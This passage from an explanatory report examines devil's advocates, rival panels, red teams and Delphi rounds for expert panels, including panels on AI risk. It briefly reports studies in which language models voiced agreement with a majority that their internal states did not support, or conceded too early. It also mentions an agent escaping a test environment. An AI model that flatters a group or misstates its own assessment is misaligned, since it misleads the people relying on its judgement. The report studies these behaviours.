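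The participants were young Koreans playing roles for an hour or two, and a panel of professors might treat a rephrased objection differently. But an objection is still likely to lose force when nobody on the panel stands behind it, so a secretariat that wants to protect a nervous member should ask a respected colleague, rather than a chatbot, to present the argument.

Hiding the AI carries different risks. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), 905 people chatted in groups of three for ten minutes without being told that some teammates were AI. They identified only 31% of the AI teammates. People grouped with one other person and a contrarian AI felt about 0.7 standard deviations less safe than people in all-human groups, and their discussions were about 0.9 standard deviations worse.

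The contrarian AI did seem to improve results on one task, in which people ranked salvaged items by their value for survival in freezing weather. Its human teammates' individual rankings improved more than those of people in all-human groups. But people grouped with two supportive AIs also improved more than those in all-human groups, so opposition may not have been the cause. There were no such gains on the other two tasks, which were on ethics and creative writing. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) likewise found that a contrarian AI reduced safety and satisfaction, while creative performance hardly changed.

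The two Lee experiments found no significant loss of psychological safety from AI counterarguments alone. The difference from the Yan experiment may be due to how the AI behaved. In the Lee experiments, the AI acknowledged the group's view and then asked gentle questions, and everyone knew it was an AI. The contrarian AI in the Yan experiment used more negative and moralising language than people did. A panel that wants an AI critic should tell members that it is an AI and instruct it to ask questions.

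The best result on accuracy comes from the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, in which an AI facilitator helped more groups choose the right candidate. After each new message, a model scored from 0 to 100 how useful a summary, a prompt to a quiet member or a devil's advocate message would be. If the highest score was above 70, a second step wrote that message. The score for devil's advocacy rose when members agreed quickly without discussing alternatives, a rule that a human chair could sensibly apply too. But nearly all participants also received a summary, and the experiment didn't test the three kinds of message separately, so it's unknown how much the devil's advocate contributed.

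The AI-assisted groups also sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement than unaided groups. This suggests that agreement is not necessarily a sign of failure, since a group should agree when a question has a clear answer and the group finds it.

A secretariat could go further and have several models debate the safety evidence, but *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that models' tendency to be agreeable can make them agree too early, with lower accuracy than a single model working alone. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had given in to a unanimous majority and, in three of the four models, found evidence that the original premise was still represented. The models' stated agreement was therefore stronger than their internal states supported, as with manufactured consensus on a human panel.

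A safer use is to give one model the whole file before the panel meets and ask it for the twenty strongest objections to release. Members can then discard the bad ones, and anyone who finds an objection convincing should defend it as their own. The model shouldn't come from the company under review. The secretariat should publish the prompt, since a request for "possible concerns" will get a milder list than a request for reasons to refuse.

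### Choosing a method and spotting a token advocate

If the ballots show a real split, the chair should start with the people who disagree. In the example panel, members 8 and 9 can write the case against release in their own names, with help from the secretariat and the same access to the company as the proposers. An assigned advocate adds little in this case and may distract from them.

Devil's advocacy is worth using when a panel has one definite proposal, little time and almost no opposition. The typical case is an easy consensus on a company's safety report. Dialectical inquiry suits questions where the panel could recommend quite different courses, such as licensing or liability rules, and the choice depends on untested assumptions. If the panel already has two camps, dialectical inquiry also gives them equal time and makes each produce a plan that the other can examine.

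Neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry is well suited to estimating a probability. A critic assigned to attack a 10% estimate can show that it is too low, but the panel may then raise it too far. For a routine question with good evidence, a chair can reasonably skip both methods.

A panel can also appoint a devil's advocate for show, then mention "rigorous internal challenge" in its report although nobody expected the challenge to change anything. An observer can usually recognise this from the arrangements alone. The chair names the critic only at the meeting, or gives the critic ten minutes at the end of the agenda. The critic has seen the proposal but not the evidence behind it, and nobody has to reply in writing. Another warning sign is that the same good-humoured person plays the part every time, because colleagues learn to wait for the criticism to end.

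Another sign of token advocacy is that the advocate raises general worries the proposers have already answered, such as "the technology is moving fast", and avoids the assumption the recommendation depends on. After the discussion, members list more reasons for what they already believed, as the people in Nemeth's first study did. The advocate then votes for the proposal without explaining which objections the replies settled.

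Good proposals normally survive criticism, so an unchanged recommendation does not by itself show that the panel ignored the critic. The observer should look for smaller changes, such as a new condition, an extra test or an assumption that the panel now reports as uncertain. If there are none, the observer can do a quick check by asking two supporters of the proposal to state the critic's best point and explain why it failed. Members who took the criticism seriously can do this without their notes.

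## Standing devil's advocates and rival panels in government

In most of the experiments, assigned critics argued for an hour or two about decisions that affected nobody outside the experiment. Some governments have made opposition part of their institutions, either through a permanent office whose job is to contradict its colleagues or through a rival panel that examines the same question as the official experts.

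The cases below show where particular designs went wrong, but a few chosen cases cannot show what devil's advocates and rival panels achieve on average. These cases are well documented because they led to a political fight, a lawsuit or an inquiry into a disaster, while a critic who quietly improves a routine estimate leaves little to study.

### Team A and Team B

In the 1970s the US intelligence agencies regularly wrote a joint National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet long-range nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought these estimates were too reassuring, with some reason. The 1964 estimate had forecast 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371, according to the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a retrospective chapter by the former analyst Raymond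 Garthoff.

The board proposed an experiment in "competitive analysis". William Colby, then director of central intelligence, put it off, but his successor George Bush agreed to it in 1976. Outside experts would receive the same secret data as the agencies' analysts and see whether it could support different conclusions. The outsiders became known as Team B and the analysts as Team A. Team B consisted of three teams, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives, and the advisory board took an active part in choosing their members, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978).

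The team on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that Soviet leaders did not accept mutual deterrence and were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that they might feel strong enough within ten years to challenge the West directly. It accused the official analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did.

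The two sides drafted separately and held three formal meetings. The Senate committee found a real exchange of views on the technical questions but little on Soviet objectives, where the agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious outsiders. One-sided accounts of the exercise soon leaked to the press. The exercise had little direct effect on the official estimate, and Garthoff found that it mostly made some passages more cautious.

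In January 1977 Bush issued another estimate on Soviet objectives, which set out two lines of argument side by side. In *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush)*, he told recipients that this format should help them to understand the argument "rather than to resolve it". For a convener, the format is probably the most useful result of the dispute.

Garthoff judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate had proved wrong, and that the errors always overstated the threat. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the real figure was 235. It predicted a mobile anti-missile system that never appeared. It even treated the lack of evidence for a new Soviet method of detecting submarines as a reason for concern. When a panel reasons this way, a lack of evidence can never count against its view, so observers should worry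 if a panel starts to do it.

The Senate committee had praised the technical work, but American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy were further from the Soviet figures after Team B than before it. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compares the two, using Soviet archives. Accuracy is measured as the radius within which half the warheads land. Before Team B, the agencies put this radius at about 470 metres for the newest Soviet missiles, and after 1976 they generally assumed about 400. The Soviet figures were 650 to 700. A warhead's power to destroy a hardened silo falls roughly with the square of this radius, so the old estimate made each warhead look a little over twice as effective as it was, and the new one about three times.

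Garthoff attributes such changes to new evidence rather than to Team B's arguments, so the exercise may not have caused the error. But a good discussion between well-informed people did not catch it. The committee deliberately judged only the procedure, not which side was right. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended Team B, objected at the time that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without considering its accuracy. His objection was sound, although the archives later contradicted Team B.

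Team B's criticism of the CIA's methods has held up better than its forecasts. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (CIA, 1977), a draft review by the intelligence community's own staff, agreed that analysts had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans (mirror-imaging) and had neglected Soviet military writings. It also found that Team B's alternative was "asserted, not documented". According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former Soviet officials later told American interviewers that they had not believed the nuclear balance was stable, so in that respect they did think differently from the Americans. But they said this was because they feared an American first strike, an explanation that a team chosen for its belief in Soviet ambition was unlikely to suggest.

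The senators disagreed about whether the one-sided membership mattered. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to pick people who disagreed with them. Moynihan's defence works for a devil's advocate, who only has to find faults. But the board and Bush had asked Team B for alternative estimates, which is closer to dialectical inquiry. The committee found that the team on objectives spent much of its effort attacking earlier estimates, so readers received a critique presented as an alternative estimate.

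### The Israeli unit that argues the opposite

Israel created a standing devil's advocate after Egypt and Syria attacked it by surprise in October 1973. Its military intelligence had firmly believed that Egypt was not ready for war. On the recommendation of the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, military intelligence set up a small unit called Ipcha Mistabra (Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely") to challenge its own assessments. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, writes that the unit later had fewer officers and a lower-ranking commander, and had lost its relevance by October 2023. According to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later*, it was down to a handful of staff.

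Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarises a December letter, reported by Israel's Channel 12, in which the head of the army's devil's advocate unit described his earlier warnings. He sent notes to decision-makers across the army and the government on 21 and 26 September. He also made his case at an annual strategy session on 26 September and at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence the next day. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering.

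By this account, the critic had access to top officials and was right on the main point, but he wrote it himself after the event. His warning of a "confrontation" was also vague, since Israel and Hamas had already fought several wars, and a reader who believed it might have prepared for rockets rather than for thousands of fighters crossing the border.

Another difficulty with a permanent devil's advocate is that colleagues expect it to disagree whether or not anything is wrong. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an attack is 2%, and the unit warns of one in 80% of the autumns that precede an attack and in 60% of the others. By Bayes' rule, its warning raises the chance only to about 2.6%. If an ordinary analyst warns in 40% of the autumns before an attack and in 2% of the others, that analyst's warning raises the chance to 29%. This is why a sensible reader can give little weight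 to the unit's conclusion alone and has to examine its reasons. In the letter, as The Times of Israel quotes it, the head of the unit mentions no recipient who had to reply to his reasons.

More specific evidence was available elsewhere in the same organisation. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, found that junior analysts and border sentries had correctly reported that Hamas was preparing a large attack. A sergeant in an intelligence unit warned by email that Hamas had trained for its written plan, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall". A lieutenant colonel said of the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." As the letter describes them, the devil's advocate's notes relied on regional politics rather than on this plan. Anyone who read both the strategic argument and the training reports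 would have had a much stronger reason to act.

Inquiries since then have mostly confirmed that the problem was not a lack of information. The army's 2025 report found that intelligence had vastly underestimated Hamas for years, according to the German broadcaster DW. A panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman then reviewed 25 inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. It concluded that direct intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", according to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. Ynetnews reported that Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff at the time of the attack, first heard of Jericho Wall two weeks into the war, although he had once headed military intelligence.

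Another retired general, Roni Numa, has led a panel on how the army handled the reports about Hamas's plans from 2018 onwards. In July 2026 he blamed the failure on a reliance on technology, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). The army has published only a small part of Turgeman's findings, and Halevi has publicly called for a state commission of inquiry, as The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief* reports. The letter is still the main public source on what the recipients did with the four September warnings.

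### A hand-picked panel on climate

In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, formed the Climate Working Group from five scientists known for their scepticism about mainstream climate science. Their task was to provide a "balanced" view and challenge the existing consensus, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026) reports that, shortly before, the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment.

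The Department of Energy published the group's report, which questioned the severity of global warming, on 29 July 2025. On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to withdraw its "endangerment finding", the determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health, on which US climate rules depend.

In September 2025 more than 85 climate scientists published a joint rebuttal of over 400 pages, arguing that the report contained errors and used evidence selectively. The same month, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that the evidence behind the endangerment finding had grown stronger since the EPA adopted it in 2009.

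The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on 12 August 2025. They relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires official advisory committees to meet in public, open their records and include a balance of viewpoints. The government first argued that the law did not apply because the group's five members had only met to exchange facts or information. The department also dissolved the group and argued that this left nothing to decide.

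Judge William Young rejected the first argument on 17 September 2025 but refused to issue a preliminary injunction because he found no irreparable harm, *Mass. Federal Judge Rules 'Secret' Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (Mealey's, 2025) reports. The Justice Department later stopped contesting the transparency claim, and the judge ordered the release of the group's records, which indicate that it had met in secret at least 18 times. On 30 January 2026 he ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law. The department had not denied that the meetings were closed and the membership unbalanced, and these violations were now "established as a matter of law", Friedman reported in *The New York Times*.

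The ruling concerned how the department had formed and run the group, not whether its science was right. It came six months after the report and long after the EPA had published its proposal, so the law did more to expose the arrangement than to prevent it.

### Manufactured dissent

The Climate Working Group is a clear example of manufactured dissent, in which a convener presents disagreement as wider or better supported than it is among the people who study the question. Manufactured dissent is the counterpart of manufactured consensus. It creates false balance, the impression that two views have similar support when one has far less.

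The five scientists may well have believed every word they wrote, but the way they were selected distorted the panel. If ten of the 200 specialists on a question reject the usual answer, the chance that five names drawn at random would all come from those ten is about one in ten million. When a convener assembles such a panel and it agrees unanimously, readers learn what the convener wanted but almost nothing about opinion in the field.

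The dissenters have a fair complaint, because by the same arithmetic a random draw of five would include none of the ten about 77% of the time. An honestly chosen panel may therefore never hear the minority's case. A convener can correct for this by seating people from each main position, as long as the convener publishes how the seats were allocated and has both sides meet together. The Department of Energy did neither of these things, and it described a panel from one side of the debate as a source of balance.

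Manufactured dissent would be harder to detect on AI risk because the field is divided. A minister could find five respected researchers who think loss of control is a fantasy, or five who expect it within a few years. Either group could write a competent unanimous report, and there would be no settled science to show how unrepresentative it was. A government that wants to avoid regulating AI can often justify waiting by pointing to a dispute among experts, without proving that the danger is small. A government that wants emergency powers can likewise cite the five who expect loss of control soon.

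A majority can also misuse the accusation of false balance to shut out a minority that has good evidence. Readers can check the panel against a survey of the field taken before the convener appoints anyone, but the survey doesn't prove that the majority is right.

### The UK's unfinished red teams

A red team attacks a plan or system to find its weaknesses. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's July 2024 report on the country's preparedness recommended that the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland use red teams regularly. The teams would come from outside government and the civil service and would challenge the principles, evidence, policies and advice behind emergency planning. They would be separate from the scientists who advise ministers during a crisis.

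In its reply, the UK government agreed that red teams were effective but did not commit to bringing them in from outside, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. In its June 2025 progress update, the government marked the neighbouring recommendation, on publishing regular preparedness reports, as closed, but not the one on red teams (UK Government, 2025).

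The government has reason to hesitate. Officials can test a plan sooner than outsiders, who need security clearance and time to learn how emergency planning works. But officials may share the assumption that most needs testing, and they have to keep working with the people they criticise.

The recommendation also leaves open who would appoint the teams, how much information they would see and whether ministers would have to reply to them. These details could decide whether the teams have any effect. No evidence yet shows whether such teams would improve emergency planning in the UK.

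### What separates the cases

| | Who chose the dissenters | Evidence they saw | Who had to answer them | What hindsight showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team B on Soviet objectives | Bush, with an advisory board that thought the estimates too mild | The same secret data as the official analysts | Junior analysts, at formal meetings | A partly sound criticism of method, but mostly wrong forecasts |
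| Israeli devil's advocate unit | The army, as a permanent post | Inside military intelligence, but the reported warnings do not cite the attack plan | No reported duty to reply | A correct but general warning |
| Climate Working Group | The energy secretary | Published research, open to everyone | Nobody before publication | Rejected by scientific reviews; unlawful in how it was formed and run |
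| UK red teams | Open | Open | Open | Not yet tested |

Team B and the Climate Working Group both contradicted the official experts but largely agreed with the people who had asked for them, whereas the Israeli unit contradicted its own superiors. An observer should check what the person who picked the dissenters hoped to hear. Dissenters who confirm what that person already believes don't need much courage, and that person has little reason to look for flaws in their argument.

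A company that picks its own external reviewers can choose people who are independent of it but already share its view of the risk, and their contracts and declarations of interest would look normal. The remedy is to have somebody with no stake in the outcome choose the reviewers. For a review of a company's AI model, a national academy could ask both the company and its critics for names, then draw up a list of candidates. The chair would then publish the list and the reasons for each appointment.

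Access to the evidence is necessary, but Team B had full access and still got most of its forecasts wrong. The Israeli case suggests the critic also needs the uncomfortable raw reports, such as the sergeant's email, not just the summaries senior people have accepted. On an AI panel, the equivalent would be logs of an agent's behaviour and notes from staff who objected to a release. The EU's scientific panel would have difficulty reviewing such material, because only three of its members may read the documents a company hands over.

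The duty to answer is the easiest of these conditions to add. A named official of similar rank to the critic could have two weeks to reply in writing, accept or reject each main argument, and state what evidence would show the official to be wrong. In September 2023, this duty would have required an official to write down why they believed Hamas was deterred and what preparations would suggest otherwise. That might not have prevented the attack, but officials could have compared the sergeant's reports with the written list of warning signs. The EU panel's formal alerts have a similar weakness, since the AI Office may close one without acting on it.

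A standing critic should also date every warning and state the event, the deadline and the probability. Without such a record, outsiders can't tell whether the September 2023 warnings were unusually perceptive or resembled many others that did not come true. Even when a unit is well calibrated, most events it gives a 10% chance will not happen, and a client who understands this from the start is less likely to shrink the office after repeated false alarms.

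## Delphi and other anonymous rounds

The dissenters in the government cases mostly argued openly, and officials who do this may face consequences later. Delphi removes most of that risk by keeping members anonymous to each other. But anonymity can weaken an objection, as it did in the experiment by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, where an AI posted junior members' arguments as its own. The result of a Delphi therefore depends heavily on what the organiser passes on between rounds and when they end the rounds.

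### From RAND to an online questionnaire

The RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the early 1950s to obtain a reliable expert consensus, which people often use when they have no empirical evidence (Khodyakov, 2023). *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains what each part of the procedure is for. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people. Controlled feedback, in which the organiser decides what members see between rounds, keeps out discussion that serves members' own interests rather than the question. At the end the organiser computes a group answer, usually the median, so members don't have to agree and may still be far apart.

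In RAND's experiments, students typically estimated about 20 figures, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The experimenters sent back the median and the two quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarter of the answers, and the students estimated again. In some experiments, students whose answers fell outside the middle half also wrote down their reasons, and everyone received a summary.

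An online version can follow the same plan with fuller feedback. The nine-member example panel, whose first ballots put the chance of a serious incident caused by an AI agent anywhere from 2% to 70%, could proceed as follows:

1. The first ballots count as round one.
2. The secretariat circulates the reasons and little-known facts from the ballots, without any estimates. Members then submit a second estimate.
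3. The secretariat shows all nine estimates as dots on a line, next to the reasons for the highest and lowest. Members estimate a third time, and anyone who moves says why.
4. The process ends there, unless several estimates are still moving, in which case the secretariat adds one more round.
5. The secretariat publishes the estimates from every round and the number of members who answered each time.

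Steps 2 and 3 could be a single round, but separating them shows whether members changed their answers after reading an argument or only after seeing a number.

The wording of a question matters even more in an anonymous round than in a meeting, where members who misread it will often find out from the others. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an exercise in which only seven experts gave estimates for every task. The researchers also had to remove two experts' data because discussions after the workshop confirmed that they had misinterpreted the question. Some participants reported an urge to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. A secretariat can avoid this by giving each member the questions in a random order.

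Members' ranges are worth collecting in later rounds as well as on the first ballot. In two of Dalkey's experiments, students gave a low, a middle and a high figure instead of one number. In the second, the group's median improved on ten questions between rounds and got worse on one. When Dalkey combined the students' ranges into a single distribution, it was about three times as wide as the spread of their single estimates. The gaps between panellists' single figures may greatly understate how uncertain the panel is.

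### What members see between rounds

*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) notes that an organiser can send back every individual estimate, summary statistics or the arguments. Statistics are the easiest to prepare, but they can hide the members a convener most needs to hear from. The table shows what happens in the example panel if the two members with the highest estimates change their minds or stop answering.

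| Summary of the estimates | Round one | Members 8 and 9 move to 25% and 30% | Members 8 and 9 drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Middle half | 5–20% | 5–20% | 5–12.5% |
| Mean | 22% | 14% | 10% |
| Highest estimate | 70% | 30% | 20% |

A panel that received only the median and quartiles after round one would not learn that two members had answered 60% and 70%. If those two then moved to 25% and 30%, the median and quartiles would stay the same. The mean would fall, but it would fall further if the two stopped answering and nobody changed their mind. The secretariat should therefore publish the estimates and the number of replies from each round.

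Dalkey suggested telling each member only where they stood in the group. Member 9 would learn that everyone else had given a lower figure, which is a reason to reconsider, but would not see a median to move towards.

Members who receive only numbers can't learn much from each other. An earlier review, *Delphi*, by Rowe, Wright and Bolger, concluded that the usual feedback contains so little information that it cancels out the small benefit of removing social pressure. Dalkey found that sending back reasons as well did not improve accuracy, but the test was weak because a student guessing the number of telephones in Africa has few reasons that would help anyone else. A panellist who has watched an agent escape from a test environment has more useful reasons to share.

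Anonymity also doesn't remove all pressure to conform. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, point out that panellists may treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of status, even when it is a poor guide to expertise, and that an apparent consensus strongly influences them. In the example panel, member 4's narrow range of 8–13% could look like superior knowledge. The secretariat should circulate the reason for a narrow range along with the range.

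### When to stop, and what counts as agreement

An organiser can stop the rounds when members agree, when their answers stop changing or after a fixed number of rounds (*Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems*, 2025). Stopping at agreement is the riskiest for a panel that wants to know how far its members differ. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that the spread of answers usually keeps shrinking from round to round, so an organiser who waits long enough will often get a consensus. Members who are tired of explaining an unusual estimate can also end the process by moving it closer to the others'. A fixed number of rounds avoids this, as does stopping when answers no longer change, which allows the panel to finish with two settled camps.

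Many organisers also set a threshold for reporting "consensus". A panel of 16 sleep specialists, which *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) uses as a benchmark, required at least 75% agreement and reached it on 37 recommendations. The software study required an interquartile range (the distance between the two quartiles) of 1 or less and a standard deviation of 1.5 or less. For some questions in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and a minimum share to be on the median itself.

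Suppose 20 members rate two statements about AI companies from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Statement A gets one 2, one 3, eleven 4s and seven 5s. Statement B gets four 1s, ten 4s and six 5s.

| Threshold | Consensus on A? | Consensus on B? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% answer 4 or 5 | Yes (90%) | Yes (80%) |
| Interquartile range of 1 or less, standard deviation of 1.5 or less | Yes | Yes |
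| At least 90% within one point of the median, more than 50% on it | Yes (95% and 55%) | No (80% and 50%) |
| At least 90% within one point of the median, more than 60% on it | No | No |

Statement B passes two of the four tests even though a fifth of the panel gave it the lowest rating. An organiser who picks the threshold after seeing the answers can therefore report either consensus or no consensus, perhaps without intending to mislead. Organisers should publish the threshold before round one.

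Saeri and colleagues give two versions of the rule, shown in the last two rows. Their methods section requires more than 60% of answers on the median, while their supplement requires more than 50%. The difference is probably an editing slip, but a reader can't tell which rule decided a close case like statement A. It would be safer to report the full distribution of answers for every question and leave out the label.

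### Whether Delphi makes estimates more accurate

RAND, which developed Delphi, also published the best-known attack on it. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Sackman judged conventional Delphi "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique" and advised against using it, except perhaps as an informal exercise to stimulate ideas, until experiments had validated it.

Later experiments have been moderately favourable to Delphi. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright found that Delphi did better than a plain average of individual estimates in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. They found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, and warned that the typical laboratory Delphi differs in important ways from the original idea.

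These counts give small and large studies the same weight, and they don't show how big the differences were. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, left out two of the discussion-group studies because those studies did not measure the accuracy of quantitative estimates. This reduced the count to three against one, with two ties. They also report that a 1991 review by Woudenberg found Delphi only slightly better than unstructured discussion.

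Graefe and Armstrong then ran their own comparison of four methods with 227 students in 44 groups, 11 for each method. Each group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000. Some groups met and agreed on answers. Nominal groups estimated alone, discussed the questions and estimated alone again. Delphi groups exchanged estimates and comments by computer over two rounds. The remaining groups used a prediction market, in which people trade contracts whose final value depends on the right answer, so the price serves as the group's estimate.

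| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 |

The differences between the four methods could be due to chance. Only Delphi clearly improved on the simple average of the members' first estimates. The test probably favoured meetings, since the students had no superiors to defer to and little private information to share. The market traders couldn't explain their trades to each other, which may be why the market did poorly. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports a field experiment on long-term forecasts in which markets did as well as Delphi.

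The Delphi groups reported the most disagreement of the four but also the most confidence in their group's answers, while the groups that simply met had the least confidence. This is some reassurance for a convener who fears that members will lose faith in a result if they see how much they disagree.

### Moving towards the truth or towards the middle

Dalkey's experiments help explain why the gains are small. Between the first and second rounds, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. The further a student's first answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it and the bigger the change. Distance from the true answer had a much weaker effect. Dalkey called these effects the "pull of the median" and the pull of the true answer.

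The students who kept their first answers had usually been more accurate than those who changed. So when the others moved towards the group's average, they also moved towards the better-informed students, which improved the average. This works if the people who know most are the least willing to move. On an AI panel, the members least willing to move may instead be those who have defended a position in public for ten years.

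Dalkey also found that agreement was a weaker sign of accuracy after feedback than before it. In the first round, groups whose answers were close together tended to be more accurate. Answers were closer together in the second round, but groups made larger errors than first-round groups with the same spread. Dalkey concluded that the students had converged too much.

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, tested whether written reasons help people change their answers for the better. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about coming events. After each answer, they showed the person 6 to 18 other people's answers with reasons, always making sure that two-thirds disagreed with the person's own. Even so, people changed at most just over one answer in ten, and about as many changes were for the worse as for the better. Neither larger groups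 nor a wider range of reasons improved accuracy.

Everyone faced a majority against them, whether they were right or wrong, so the size of the majority gave them no information and only the reasons could help. The result is slightly more encouraging than it looks, because most people were right at first on eight of the ten questions. If about as many people switched from right to wrong as from wrong to right, those who were wrong must have switched at a higher rate. But the effect was too weak to make the group more accurate.

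The example panel shows why nobody can judge this from the estimates alone. Member 8 moves from 60% to 25% and member 9 from 70% to 30%, and the panel's mean falls from 22% to 14%. If no serious incident happens by the end of 2029, the Brier score improves from 0.048 to 0.018. If one happens, it worsens from 0.61 to 0.75. On average, the lower mean scores better only if the true chance of an incident is below about 18%, halfway between the two means. Whether it is below 18% is part of what the client wanted to find out.

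Narrowing is therefore no evidence of accuracy, and the secretariat has to look at the reasons that members 8 and 9 give for moving.

### Variants that keep the disagreement

In a policy Delphi, the organiser looks for the strongest opposing views on a policy and the reasons for them, instead of a single best estimate. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used one with 29 European AI experts over two rounds in mid-2024. The researchers used the first round to find the issues on which the experts disagreed most, such as gaps in the EU's rules and whether Europe needs an industrial policy for AI. The experts assessed feasibility, desirability and importance as well as agreement, and gave written reasons. The researchers graded consensus as high, medium or low, which is more informative than a single cut-off. Few respondents came from industry, which may account for some of the agreement.

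Rating desirability and feasibility on separate scales, as in a policy Delphi, helps to locate a disagreement. Suppose two members both oppose licensing advanced models. One thinks licences would be desirable but that no regulator could check compliance. The other thinks a regulator could easily check compliance but that licences would protect the largest companies. A plain vote records both as opposed, while the separate ratings show that a convincing inspection method would win over only the first.

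Nominal groups, like those in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, make private estimates, as in Delphi, but hold a discussion between them. Participants rated this method best on seven of eight measures, including cooperation and satisfaction with the process. Members are not anonymous during the discussion, which helps a confident dissenter who can answer questions on the spot but may silence a junior one. Because the final estimates are private, a member who kept quiet can still record a different view.

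The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines group discussion with Delphi's summaries. In the version that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes, each expert first studies the risk model alone, estimates every quantity in it and writes a reason for each estimate. The organisers collect the estimates and lead a discussion of them. Each expert then receives a summary and submits a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine the second estimates. To reduce overconfidence, experts normally give each estimate in four steps: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest.

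Nobody can yet check an IDEA estimate of, say, how many successful cyberattacks a model adds. The closest available tests are of nominal groups, which follow the same basic sequence of a private estimate, discussion and a second private estimate. Graefe and Armstrong report mixed results from these tests. A 1973 study by Gustafson and colleagues found that nominal groups beat both Delphi and ordinary meetings, while a 1981 study by Fischer found no difference from either. In Graefe and Armstrong's own experiment, the discussion added little to a simple average.

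Some users of IDEA also weight experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers the organisers already know. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) warns that this often gives all the weight to a very small minority of experts, and in many cases to just one. The example panel's answer could then be 2% or 70%, depending on whether member 1 or member 9 did best on the test. Good test questions are also hard to find, and skill at answering them may not carry over to unprecedented events. An equal-weight median is less ambitious, but a convener can explain it in one sentence.

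### Delphi studies of AI risk

The largest recent example is the study by Saeri and colleagues, in which 272 people from 37 countries took part in three online rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could count, 163 completed the survey. Of the participants who stated an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% (nine people) at leading AI companies. About 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America.

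Participants rated 24 risks, from toxic content to AI with dangerous capabilities. They estimated how severe the harm would be over five years, and rated who was most vulnerable and who was responsible for preventing it. Between rounds they saw histograms of the ratings and the written comments, along with an AI-drafted summary. One summary, on AI that pursues its own goals, described a disagreement between experts who thought the risk unlikely but "rapidly catastrophic" and others who found it implausible with current systems. Some participants used the feedback. One wrote that "after further reflection" they now considered governments and regulators highly responsible for preventing AI that works worse for some groups. Another complained that colleagues were ignoring how often users provoke toxic content.

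Of the participants, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. As in the example panel, the effect of losing the other 58 depends on who they were and on whether their earlier ratings still count. The main text doesn't compare the final ratings with the first, so readers can't tell how much of the agreement was there from the start. The survey software also pre-filled members' earlier answers, which saved time but made it easier to leave them unchanged. The researchers have published their data, so outsiders should be able to investigate some of this.

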